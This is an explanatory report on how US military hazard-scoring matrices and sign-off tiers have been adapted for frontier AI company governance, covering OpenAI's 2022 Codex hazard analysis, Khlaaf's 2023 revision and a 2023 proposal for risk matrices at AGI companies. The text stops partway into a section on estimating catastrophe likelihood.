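# Proposals to use risk matrices and escalation tiers in the governance of frontier AI companies

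## How the US military scores hazards and decides who may accept them

A risk matrix is a table that ranks outcomes by severity and likelihood and assigns a level of risk to each pair of ranks. An escalation tier is a rule that sends a decision to a more senior person or body as the risk rises. The US military combines the two by having engineers score each hazard in a vehicle, weapon or other system, then using the score to determine how senior an official must sign off before anyone is exposed to it. Since 2022, researchers, raters, regulators and AI companies have proposed or adopted parts of this arrangement for companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. OpenAI adapted the military scheme in a 2022 hazard analysis of its code-writing model Codex. Other proposals drew similar tools from finance, aviation, nuclear power or general risk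 standards rather than directly from the military.

Several of the proposals concern frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. A framework typically lists levels of dangerous ability, along with the safeguards the company will add or the work it will stop when a model reaches each level.

The military model rests on two documents. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, supplies the definitions, the scales and the matrix. A separate instruction names the officials who sign. (The department now calls itself the Department of War; the older documents keep the older name.)

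### Hazard, mishap and risk

The standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. For example, a corroded brake line is a hazard, and a crash it causes is a mishap. Severity is how serious the mishap's consequences would be, probability is how likely the mishap is, and risk is the combination of the two.

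The definition of a mishap covers only unintentional harm, except for environmental damage, so it excludes sabotage. This matters when applying the scheme to AI, because frontier companies worry about deliberate misuse of their models as well as model failures.

Revision D of the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) required programs to report residual mishap risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, to the appropriate authority for acceptance. Revision E dropped the term "residual risk." In *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing for defense engineers, Rodriguez (2012) gave two reasons. First, the concept called for acceptance at only one point, but since March 2007 the department had required acceptance before any exposure to a known hazard. Second, it encouraged programs to "close" hazards and stop looking for ways to reduce the risk further.

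Three terms replaced it. Initial risk is the first assessment, kept on file as a fixed baseline. Target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach with safeguards. Event risk is the risk from a particular configuration of hardware and software during a test, a demonstration or fielding (when units start to use the system). Writers on AI governance have mostly kept the older phrase.

### The two scales and the matrix

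Severity has four categories. One qualifying consequence is enough to place a hazard in a category.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
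| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing one or more work days | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The financial bounds rise tenfold at each step, but the scale for harm to people stops at death. A mishap that kills one soldier falls in category 1, as does one that kills three hundred people. Anyone who uses the scale for AI harms that could reach thousands of people has to add higher categories to distinguish between death tolls.

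Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that no longer exist. Each level has one description for a single item and another for a whole fleet.

| Level | For one item | For a fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | Occurs continuously |
| B Probable | Will occur several times in its life | Will occur frequently |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | Will occur several times |
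| D Remote | Unlikely but possible in its life | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that it may never occur in its life | Unlikely but possible |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

Programs should prefer representative data on how often a failure happens, and fall back on the verbal descriptions when they have none. The main text gives a number only for the Improbable level, which generally means less than one in a million. A program must write down any other numerical definitions it uses.

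A severity category and a probability level together make a risk assessment code, such as 2C. Older texts call this code a hazard risk index. The matrix assigns each code to one of four risk levels.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
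| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Only a hazard of Negligible severity can be rated Low. A hazard that could kill someone is still rated Medium when the mishap is Improbable (cell 1E, which some secondary pages misreport). It stops having a risk rating only when designers eliminate it, which puts it at level F. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level.

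Critics object that coarse ranks like these can hide large differences in risk. A program must still use the matrix with these definitions and codes unless its military department or agency formally approves a tailored version, which must derive from the same tables.

### Who signs

The rule on who may accept hazards is in Department of Defense Instruction (DoDI) 5000.88, *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), and it confirms the usual account.

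| Risk level | Codes | Who accepts the risk | Users' representative must concur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B | Component acquisition executive, or the defense acquisition executive | Yes |
| Serious | 1D, 2C, 3A, 3B | An official at program executive officer level | Yes |
| Medium | 1E, 2D, 2E, 3C, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Program manager | No |
| Low | 4C, 4D, 4E | Program manager | No |

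A program manager runs one acquisition program, and a program executive officer oversees a portfolio of them. The component acquisition executive is the top acquisition official of a military department or defense agency, and the defense acquisition executive is the top acquisition official for the whole Department of Defense. In joint programs, officials of the lead service or agency sign the risk acceptances.

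The users' representative speaks for the people who will bear the risk. For fielding, this is a command or agency with a formal mandate to represent users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. The representative must be equivalent in rank to the official who accepts the risk, so a junior liaison officer cannot concur with an executive's decision. The representative must concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, so a refusal should stop the decision at that level.

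The department sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, which it defines as risk that the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". No cell of the matrix prohibits acceptance, so a component acquisition executive may accept even a 1A hazard if the users' representative agrees.

The scoring is a weak point in the scheme because the lead systems engineer, who assesses the hazards, works for the program manager. If the engineer rates a potentially fatal mishap Improbable instead of Remote, its code changes from 1D to 1E. The decision then moves from the portfolio level to the program manager, and the users' representative no longer has to agree. Some rules counteract this weakness. The contractor and the government both have access to the hazard log, and the program manager reports risks and acceptance decisions at technical reviews.

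### One hazard from first score to signature

In an invented example, the Army is buying 2,000 vehicles with a lithium battery under the crew's seats, and engineers find that the cells can short-circuit when the hull flexes. The hazard is the vulnerable battery, and the mishap is a fire with the crew inside.

A fire could kill the crew, so the severity category is 1. Early testing suggests about one fire per 200 vehicle lifetimes, or ten across the fleet. That rate fits the program's recorded definition of Occasional, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred over a vehicle's life, so the probability level is C. The code is therefore 1C, which is a High risk, and the engineers enter it in the hazard tracking system as the initial risk.

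They then look for safeguards in an order that the standard fixes, from most to least effective:

1. Choose a design or material that eliminates the hazard.
2. Change the design to reduce severity or probability.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an automatic cut-off.
4. Add warning devices.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A battery that cannot burn would eliminate the hazard, but it is too heavy for this vehicle. The engineers instead stiffen the battery mount, add a switch that cuts the current when a cell overheats, and fit an alarm. The Army also plans an evacuation drill. The drill belongs to the fifth step, which programs should avoid relying on alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards such as this one. The target risk is 1D.

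A trial with soldiers is due before the new mount is ready. The vehicles in the trial have the old mount and no switch, so the event risk is still 1C, which is High. No one may get in until the component acquisition executive has accepted that risk for this event and a peer from the soldiers' command has concurred.

Later tests of the finished design show a rate of about one fire per 4,000 vehicle lifetimes, or an expected half a fire across the fleet. That falls in the program's band for Remote, between one in a million and one in a thousand. A fire could still kill someone, so the severity stays at 1. The residual score is 1D, Serious, and an official at program executive officer level accepts the risk for fielding after the users' representative concurs. The tracking system now holds the initial, target and event scores, the safeguards, the test evidence and both acceptances. If three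 vehicles burn in the first year, the program has to score the hazard again, and a return to 1C would send the decision back to the component acquisition executive.

### Software gets a different matrix

The battery's score depends on a fire rate that engineers can measure. For software, the standard describes the probability that a single function will fail as "difficult at best" to determine, and it rules out historical data as a basis for the estimate. Severity and probability alone are therefore not enough to assess the risk from software.

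Programs instead combine the severity category with the software's degree of control over hardware. The five degrees range from autonomous software, which controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of safely detecting a problem and intervening before a mishap, to software with no bearing on safety. The combination gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the program must do. Autonomous software that could cause a death has index 1 and requires analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing.

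This second matrix looks like the first, but the department states that it does not assess risk. If a program does not complete the checks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then either pays for the checks or prepares a formal assessment so that someone can accept a High risk under the acceptance rule.

A company that scores its AI models on severity and probability alone is using a method that the Department of Defense considers insufficient for software.

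### Whether the rules still hold

The 2012 text of revision E refers readers to DoDI 5000.02 to identify the officials who may accept risks. That reference is out of date because the systems engineering rules have moved to DoDI 5000.88, according to a table in the current version of 5000.02, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020). Change 1 to the standard, issued in September 2023, refers more generally to the "5000 series", according to the reference site AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

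In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that program executive offices would become portfolio acquisition executives (PAEs). The chain of authority would run "directly from the program manager to the PAE" (quoted in Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Army planned to replace a dozen program executive offices with six PAEs (Sherman, 2025, *Army identifies leadership slate for sweeping acquisition overhaul*). The Air Force has designated PAEs for all 17 of its portfolios. Its change of title took effect on 4 July 2026, and its *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the old and new titles in its process guide as synonyms until policy is updated.

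The official who accepts Serious risks therefore has a new title in much of the military, but the rule is the same. In September 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still showed the November 2020 version of 5000.88, with no amendments. The rule may change, because Hegseth's chain ends at the portfolio executive, while High risks go one office higher. *Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System* (2025), a summary of the reform memo by the vendor Carahsoft, says the new executives can waive technical standards that neither statute nor safety requires, and anticipates updates to the 5000 series. That power should not extend to safety standards, but a rewritten 5000.88 could still change who accepts High risks.

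MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 remains in force. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as active and most current, and the Air Force (2026) cites the standard's matrix in a supplement of 1 May 2026 for the AEDC, a test complex. The supplement departs from the general rule by letting the commander of the complex, which runs the tests, approve High risks without outside coordination beforehand. Safety offices at two higher headquarters receive notice within five working days after the approval.

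No draft of revision F existed as of October 2024, the date of the last detailed public account. In that account, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported for the Pentagon's engineering office that a technical group had found 62 gaps in revision E. The joint working group above it had not yet recommended whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favor of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it with references to non-government standards. If the joint working group recommends revision and the Defense Standardization Council approves, the Air Force will write revision F in increments.

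### Scoring tiers, escalation tiers and seven elements

People use the word "tier" for two things that the military keeps separate. Scoring tiers sort risks by size into High, Serious, Medium and Low. The program manager, the portfolio official and the component acquisition executive form the escalation tiers, which determine who decides whether to accept a risk. There are four scoring tiers but only three escalation tiers, because the same official signs for both Medium and Low risks.

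A company can score its risks without escalating any decisions, for example by color-coding the risks on a chart and leaving every decision to the same executive. It could also send every model release to its board without scoring anything. In AI policy, "risk tier" also means a band of risk or capability with safeguards fixed in advance. Such a tier sets out what engineers must build, but may leave open who decides whether the result is safe enough.

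Seven elements of the military model can be compared with the AI proposals. The last is the hardest to apply to AI companies, because soldiers have a command that can speak for them at the same rank as the person accepting the risk, but the public affected by an AI model has no such body inside the company.

| Element | In the military model | What would count at an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
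| Severity scale | Four categories with criteria for people, environment and money | Defined ranks of harm, beyond a list of feared outcomes |
| Probability scale | Five levels, plus Eliminated | Ranks or numbers for the likelihood of harm; a measure of the model's ability alone is not enough |
| Fixed matrix | One matrix, with formal approval for any variant | A table that the company adopts before it scores a model |
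| Named authority that rises with risk | Program manager, program executive officer level, component acquisition executive | Named offices, more senior at each higher level |
| Acceptance before people are exposed | A signature before each test or fielding that exposes people to a known hazard | A signature before release, and before risky use inside the company |
| Record of initial and residual risk | A tracking system with scores, safeguards, evidence and acceptances | Scores from before and after safeguards, on file together |
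| Concurrence by the users' representative | A peer of the signer agrees to Serious and High risks | Agreement from someone of equal rank who speaks for those at risk |

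## OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis of Codex and Khlaaf's 2023 revision

OpenAI trained Codex on public code from GitHub so that it could write programs from descriptions in plain English. Programmers used it through an API, which lets other software call the model, or through GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed the dangers of releasing such a model. Heidy Khlaaf, one of the paper's two primary authors, was a safety engineer at the company. The paper borrows from the US military more directly than most AI documents do, taking its four severity categories, five probability levels and two-character codes from the military standard MIL-STD-882E, which it cites.

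### Abilities, losses and severity

The team tested what Codex could do before scoring any hazard, because nobody had the rough knowledge of its abilities that engineers have when they assess a new vehicle. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It failed at tasks that required several processes to run at once and stay synchronized. It did best when a task fitted into one function or module, and it could not design a whole system from high-level requirements, such as those for an aircraft. The team used these results to estimate how probable each hazard was.

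They then searched for hazards in six areas: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law and regulation, defense and security, and economic and environmental effects.

Khlaaf and colleagues considered the standard severity definitions insufficient for language models, so they listed four losses and incorporated them into the severity categories.

| Loss | What it covers | One of the authors' examples |
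| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 Direct harm | Physical or psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, erosion of democratic structures | The model encourages suicide in a therapy setting |
| L2 Incitement, manipulation or radicalization | The output is a significant cause of someone doing harm or joining extremists | A recommendation engine directs users to hateful content |
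| L3 Discriminatory harm | The output helps to perpetuate systemic harm to a group | Hidden discrimination between loan applicants |
| L4 Consequential error | People or institutions misjudge something, and someone's quality of life suffers | A tool claims to detect criminality from a face |

| Category | Rewritten definition |
| --- | --- |
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability; direct harm; loss of the system; irreversible, significant environmental damage |
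| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability; several people in hospital because of injury, discrimination, incitement, manipulation or radicalization; consequential error for many people; reversible, significant environmental damage |
| 3 Major | Injury; consequential error for a few people; reversible, moderate environmental damage |
| 4 Minor | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm; minimal environmental damage |

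A company would have to tighten these definitions before relying on them. The scale rates direct harm of any size as Catastrophic, and its examples of direct harm include abusive text that makes someone suffer, so a literal reading puts one user's distress in the same category as a death. Like the military scale, it also has no level above death.

### The decision bands come from an older standard

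*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) calls each pair of ranks a hazard risk index and sorts the twenty possible codes into four bands, each with its own rule. Each code falls in the same band as in a sample index in the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), known as MIL-STD-882C, but the bands differ slightly from those in revision E of that standard.

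| Codes | OpenAI's rule | Revision C's sample | Revision E's level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem at once | Unacceptable | High, except 3A (Serious) |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk | Undesirable: the managing activity decides | Serious, except 2D and 3C (Medium) |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable once management has reviewed it | Acceptable once the managing activity has reviewed it | Medium |
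| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable without review | Acceptable without review | Low |

OpenAI's bands differ from revision E's on three codes, and OpenAI's are one step stricter each time. The decision rules and the name "hazard risk index" both follow revision C. The paper's reference list contains only revision E, so the older index may have come through a handbook or working practice.

One of OpenAI's two changes to the 1993 sample is an order to stop operations in the top band, where nobody can accept the risk. In revision C, a code in the top band "might require immediate corrective action", and in revision E a senior enough official can accept even the worst risk.

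The second change is that the maker of the product now decides whether an Undesirable risk is acceptable. In revision C, a contractor had to take such a risk to the "managing activity", which is usually the government office that buys the system. OpenAI replaced the managing activity with its own management. The rule does not name a specific office, so "upper management" could mean the chief executive or the head of the product team whose launch is at stake.

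### Three hazards, scored three ways

Khlaaf and colleagues published three sample entries, which they described as illustrative and simplified. Each lists the hazard's triggers, effects, and code, the planned controls, the code after those controls, and a way to check that the controls work.

The first hazard concerns biased completions. A programmer asks Codex for code that sorts people by gender, Codex writes code that allows only two, and the application misgenders users. The team scored this 2B. The controls were usage policies, blocked completions, documentation of the model's limits and more careful selection of training data, and the team expected them to lower the score to 2C. That moves the hazard from the band where OpenAI must stop operations to the one where upper management decides.

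In the second entry, a programmer's own code contains a bug and Codex adds more defects, making the program insecure. This hazard's rating also moves from 2B to 2C because of code-analysis tools, targeted training and documentation.

The third is help with aerospace or weapons systems. A malicious state or political group describes the system it wants, and Codex writes part of the code. The team scored this 1E because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. With limits on request rates and on generating helper functions, the score became 3E, which is still in the band for management review.

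Revision E's matrix has the same pattern as OpenAI's bands. But the opposite pattern appears in revision C's second sample table, which was separate from the index and named the official who decides on each remaining risk.

| Hazard | Codes | OpenAI's bands | Revision E | Revision C's table of deciding officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased completions; buggy code | 2B to 2C | Stop operations, then upper management | High to Serious: from the component acquisition executive to program executive officer level | High both times: service acquisition executive |
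| Weapons or aerospace help | 1E to 3E | Management review both times | Medium both times: program manager | Medium to Low: from program executive officer to program manager |

Under revision C's table, the decision would stay at the top level after the bias controls but move down one level after the weapons controls. The hazards and scores are the same in every column, so whoever sets the bands influences the outcome as much as whoever does the scoring.

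These comparisons use OpenAI's codes, which rest on OpenAI's definitions. An engineer who applied revision E's own definitions would struggle to score two of the hazards. Misgendering causes no injury that the military scale covers, and a hostile group's deliberate building of a weapon falls outside the definition of a mishap. Only the buggy code is easy to score, because a security breach has a cost in dollars.

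Another problem with the weapons entry is that its severity drops from Catastrophic to Major, even though limiting requests does not make a finished weapon less deadly. The limit makes an attempt to build one less likely to succeed, but the probability was already at E, the lowest level in use. In the military's terms, the code should have stayed at 1E, just as the battery fire stayed in category 1.

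The probability rating of E depended on what Codex could do in 2022, and "A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced. Code models have long since surpassed the 2022 Codex. If an assessor raised the probability by one level, the risk code would become 1D and the hazard would go to upper management. If the assessor raised it by two levels, the risk code would become 1C and OpenAI would have to stop.

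Probability is also hard to assign because the paper does not specify what it should be measured over, such as a single completion or the whole service. The military counts mishaps over the life of one vehicle or of a fleet, and an API has no obvious equivalent. Suppose that one completion in 2,000 is harmfully biased and that users request ten million completions a day (both figures are invented). In revision C's sample numbers, Remote runs from one in a thousand down to one in a million, so a single completion scores 2D. The whole service produces 5,000 biased completions a day, which is Frequent, so it scores 2A. Upper management could accept a 2D risk, but a 2A rating would mean shutting the service down.

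"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" acknowledges that numerical data were not always available and that it was still unknown how far each control would lower a score. The risk codes it assigns after controls are therefore forecasts. For choosing controls, the paper recommends a principle from British safety law, that the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which weighs the safety gained against the cost. It also considers whether a harm falls mainly on one group, a factor the matrix does not include. The Department of Defense had addressed a similar difficulty in 1993 by telling programs to distinguish between hazards with the same code by their social, economic and political impact.

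Khlaaf and her co-authors hoped other developers would use their severity categories for models such as GPT-3. Khlaaf's next paper on the subject mentions no further use of the index at OpenAI. The company now makes release decisions under a separate document, its Preparedness Framework.

### Khlaaf's revision

By March 2023, Khlaaf was writing for the security firm Trail of Bits and had become critical of the Codex method. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she objected that it left unclear how a company should run the assessment across many applications, and that its six areas were too general to help anyone identify hazards systematically. She still relied on a military standard, recommending that AI risk assessments build on system-level frameworks such as MIL-STD-882E. A later proposal for companies that aim to build artificial general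 intelligence drew on her version of the matrix.

Khlaaf's case for the military standard begins with the flaws of alternatives such as failure modes and effects analysis, which some AI researchers had borrowed. In this method, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Khlaaf argued that it suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically. If two processes wrongly use the same variable at the same moment, the program fails whenever those conditions recur, until engineers change the design. Analyzing single parts also misses failures that arise from how parts interact. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

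Khlaaf rejected security scoring schemes because they deal with threats to a system from its surroundings, whereas safety concerns the harm a system can do to those surroundings. She also did not accept "alignment" as a substitute for safety, since a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people.

The argument against failure rates is sound, but it also counts against the matrix Khlaaf recommends, because nobody can choose a probability level with much confidence without being able to measure how often a model fails. Khlaaf acknowledged the difficulty and left estimating likelihood to future work in machine learning and social science. Her one fully coded example is nevertheless scored 2B, which includes a probability level.

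The military standard addresses this problem with a separate matrix for software, which was already in revision C. Khlaaf did not use it, and her appendix reproduces only the matrix of severity and frequency. The closest equivalent in her paper is "production excellence", the practice of applying more rigorous development methods where the risk is greater. She conceded that many of those methods, including formal verification, do not yet work on machine-learning models.

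What she added is the operational design domain, a stated envelope of conditions within which a system should work properly. The idea comes from automated driving. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on a city street or in snow, so its developers specify the roads and conditions it can handle and assess it for those. For AI systems in general, Khlaaf described the envelope under five headings:

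- the application, from a list of 17 fields such as law, finance and human health
- the people involved, including users, data owners and anyone the model makes judgments about
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability
- assets, such as data, money and computing power

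Assessors first choose the application and the level of detail, for example the design or the finished product. They go through every heading, ask what could go wrong where the headings interact, and record each hazard with its code. After adding safeguards, they score the hazards again and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

Khlaaf's coded example is a skin cancer classifier whose training images poorly represent some groups. It is used on a patient whose skin is not white. The application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The potential effect is that the classifier labels a cancer as benign or misses it altogether. This hazard is much more precise than "biased completions", and a hospital could act on it by collecting more images or by restricting use to the groups the images cover.

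Khlaaf also revised the severity definitions. Discrimination now counts as Critical if it may cause mental or physical harm. This criterion doesn't mention hospitalization, so it fits the Codex bias entry better than the 2022 wording did. Loss of assets returns as a criterion, but without dollar amounts.

Khlaaf's appendix lists the twenty codes but omits the four decision bands and attaches no rule to any code. Assessors must continue until they have eliminated all "undesirable" risk, but without the bands they can't tell which codes count as undesirable. Two companies could both score a hazard 2C, and one could release the product while the other kept working to reduce the risk.

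### Can anyone score a model that has no fixed use?

Khlaaf's main claim is that general-purpose models have made risk assessment intractable, because they have too many applications and each brings its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore argues that a company should assess a general model separately for each intended use.

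The Codex entries give Khlaaf's argument some support. OpenAI filed biased completions under "all usages" and gave them a single code. That code cannot be right for every use, because a wrong assumption about gender does far more damage in a program that decides who receives medical treatment than in one that sorts holiday photographs.

The best reply is that a company has to decide whether to release a model before it knows what customers will do with it. A stated envelope will not restrain someone who wants help with a weapon, though it may restrain an honest hospital. The risk from that person depends on the model's ability, which a company can test without knowing the use. Revision C of the military standard leaves room for this approach, because it rates severity by the worst credible mishap and allows programs to work from severity alone early in design. OpenAI also judged by ability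 in its weapons entry, which it scored low because of what Codex could not do.

Khlaaf and West (2025) later answered part of this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argued that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and that tests of a model's general abilities do not identify the hazards of a system in the setting where it is used. However, they acknowledged that systematic safety thinking can improve such tests.

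The reply is right about severity and about ruling out hazards, because a model that cannot help with a weapon cannot do so in any application. If the model can help, the probability of harm depends on who has access and what obstacles they face, which a test of ability does not measure. Khlaaf's argument therefore holds for a model considered without terms of access. It is weaker against a release with fixed terms, because an API open to paying customers, with specified filters and limits, is a defined use that a company can score. OpenAI did roughly this when it assumed access through an API or Copilot. The approach fails when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because the company can no longer enforce its terms.

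Khlaaf's own remedy would also take more work than it appears to. Taking one main entry from each of her lists gives 6,384 combinations for a single application and more than 100,000 across all 17 fields. Most would be empty or trivial, but someone would still have to identify which ones.

### What each paper kept

| Element of the military model | Codex analysis (2022) | Khlaaf (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
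| Severity scale | Kept, with new kinds of harm | Kept, with revised wording |
| Probability scale | Kept, without the level for eliminated hazards | Labels kept, but no method for choosing one |
| Fixed matrix | Kept, with revision C's bands | Codes kept, bands dropped |
| Named authority that rises with risk | Partly: management, then upper management, with no named office | Dropped |
| Acceptance before people are exposed | Dropped: no signature required before release | Dropped: safeguards before deployment, but no signature |
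| Record of initial and residual risk | Kept | Kept, as columns in a template |
| Concurrence by the users' representative | Dropped; the authors suggest channels through which affected people can raise concerns | Dropped; affected people appear only as a heading to consider |

The 2023 paper gives better guidance than the 2022 analysis on how to find hazards, but no guidance on who should make decisions about them. A company that followed it exactly would score its hazards but have no process for escalating them.

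### From matrices to thresholds

Khlaaf's later work addresses the missing question of who decides how much risk to tolerate. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Her 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, a colleague there, separates measuring a risk from choosing how much of it to tolerate. They take the distinction from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, close to the risks of ordinary life. He also held that in a democracy, the technologist's role is limited to supplying the numbers.

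Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of both setting safety thresholds and judging whether their own systems meet them. They say Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to set a target. In established practice, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a threshold set beforehand. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because these define neither the catastrophe nor an acceptable probability. They want the kind of precision found in industrial safety standards, where a safety function at the strictest of four levels may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed.

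They cite MIL-STD-882 as another example of a standard that sets thresholds for acceptable risk, but it is a poor example because revision E lets officials accept any risk. Revision C labeled six risk codes Unacceptable, but only as suggested criteria that a program could replace. The standard supports a narrower point, that whoever accepts a risk should answer to the government and should need the agreement of those exposed to it.

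The Codex bands also fail by that standard, because they let OpenAI's upper management decide which risks the public would bear. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued in *Nature* in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do. Independent oversight would take the final decision away from the maker, as revision C did in 1993 by giving it to the buyer.

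## The 2023 proposal for risk matrices at AGI companies

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and similar companies adopt risk matrices, and suggested building on Khlaaf's matrix. AGI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at least as well as people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. They were concerned with catastrophes, which they loosely defined as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths.

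They worked from civilian sources, starting with IEC 31010, an international standard that lists common risk assessment techniques. They then searched guidelines and textbooks from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biolabs, and consulted risk managers. The military's categories came into the proposal only through Khlaaf's matrix.

### Ten techniques out of more than a hundred

The search found more than 100 techniques. Koessler and Schuett dropped those that cover only business risks or neglect rare, extreme events. They also dropped techniques for ensuring that staff carry out routine tasks correctly, and many that engineers developed to assess hardware. They favored techniques that can handle complex interactions between events, combine the views of different kinds of experts, and clarify how the future might unfold. They preferred qualitative techniques because the probability of an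 unprecedented catastrophe is hard to estimate, though they thought companies should at least attempt quantitative estimates.

| Stage | Technique | What the company does | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify risks | Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for risks in each | Recommended |
| Identify risks | Fishbone method | Traces an undesired event back to its causes | Recommended |
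| Identify risks | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analyze risks | Causal mapping | Maps causes, consequences and how they interact | Recommended |
| Analyze risks | Delphi technique | Collects and compares expert forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Analyze risks | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how one event changes the odds of others | Encouraged |
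| Analyze risks | Bow tie analysis | Draws an event's causes and consequences, with the controls on each | Recommended |
| Analyze risks | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Studies how the controls on a whole system can fail to keep it safe | Encouraged |
| Evaluate risks | Checklists | Has staff answer set questions before common decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluate risks | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

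Matrices received the top grade because they are easy to use and to show to executives or auditors, and because they let a company compare an AI catastrophe with a lawsuit or a funding shortfall on one chart. The proposal cites no study showing that companies with matrices make better decisions.

Koessler and Schuett warned that all ten techniques together would be insufficient and that companies also need to test what their models can do. They wanted assessments before training as well as before release. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, academia and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% that they should do so before training.

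### Building the matrix

A company first ranks consequences, usually on three to five levels. Each kind of harm may need its own definitions of these levels. For example, the levels could be defined by the amount of money lost for financial harm, by the number and condition of the people affected for harm to health, and by a description in words for harm to reputation.

It then ranks likelihood on a similar scale and fixes a time horizon, such as the next year. The horizon matters because a 1% risk per year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. OpenAI's Codex analysis had no stated horizon.

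Next, the company assigns a priority level to every pair of consequence and likelihood ranks. Finally, it may attach decision rules to the levels, for example that it must always act to reduce a risk that ranks highest on both.

For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggested adding a "global" category above Khlaaf's "catastrophic", which starts at a single death. They did not say where "global" should begin. They also suggested giving consequence more weight than likelihood. A global risk of middling likelihood could then have the highest priority, while a major risk of the highest likelihood would have only the second highest. (A sample matrix in IEC 31010 leans the other way.) This invented matrix fits both of their examples, with I as the highest priority:

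| Likelihood in the next year | Global | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (highest) | I | I | II | III | III |
| 4 | I | II | II | III | IV |
| 3 | I | II | III | III | IV |
| 2 | II | II | III | IV | V |
| 1 (lowest) | II | III | III | IV | V |

Every global risk falls in one of the matrix's top two levels, I or II, however unlikely the assessors think it is. This protects the company if the assessors have badly underestimated the odds. But assessors who can imagine thirty routes to a global catastrophe will put all thirty in those two levels, which gives managers little help in choosing between them.

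The consequence scale also depends on moral judgments. A trillion deaths are clearly worse than 100 million, but Koessler and Schuett saw no easy way to rank deaths against lasting environmental damage or the public losing its ability to tell what is true.

### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

Forecasts of a global catastrophe may be little more than speculation, so the proposal includes two ways around them.

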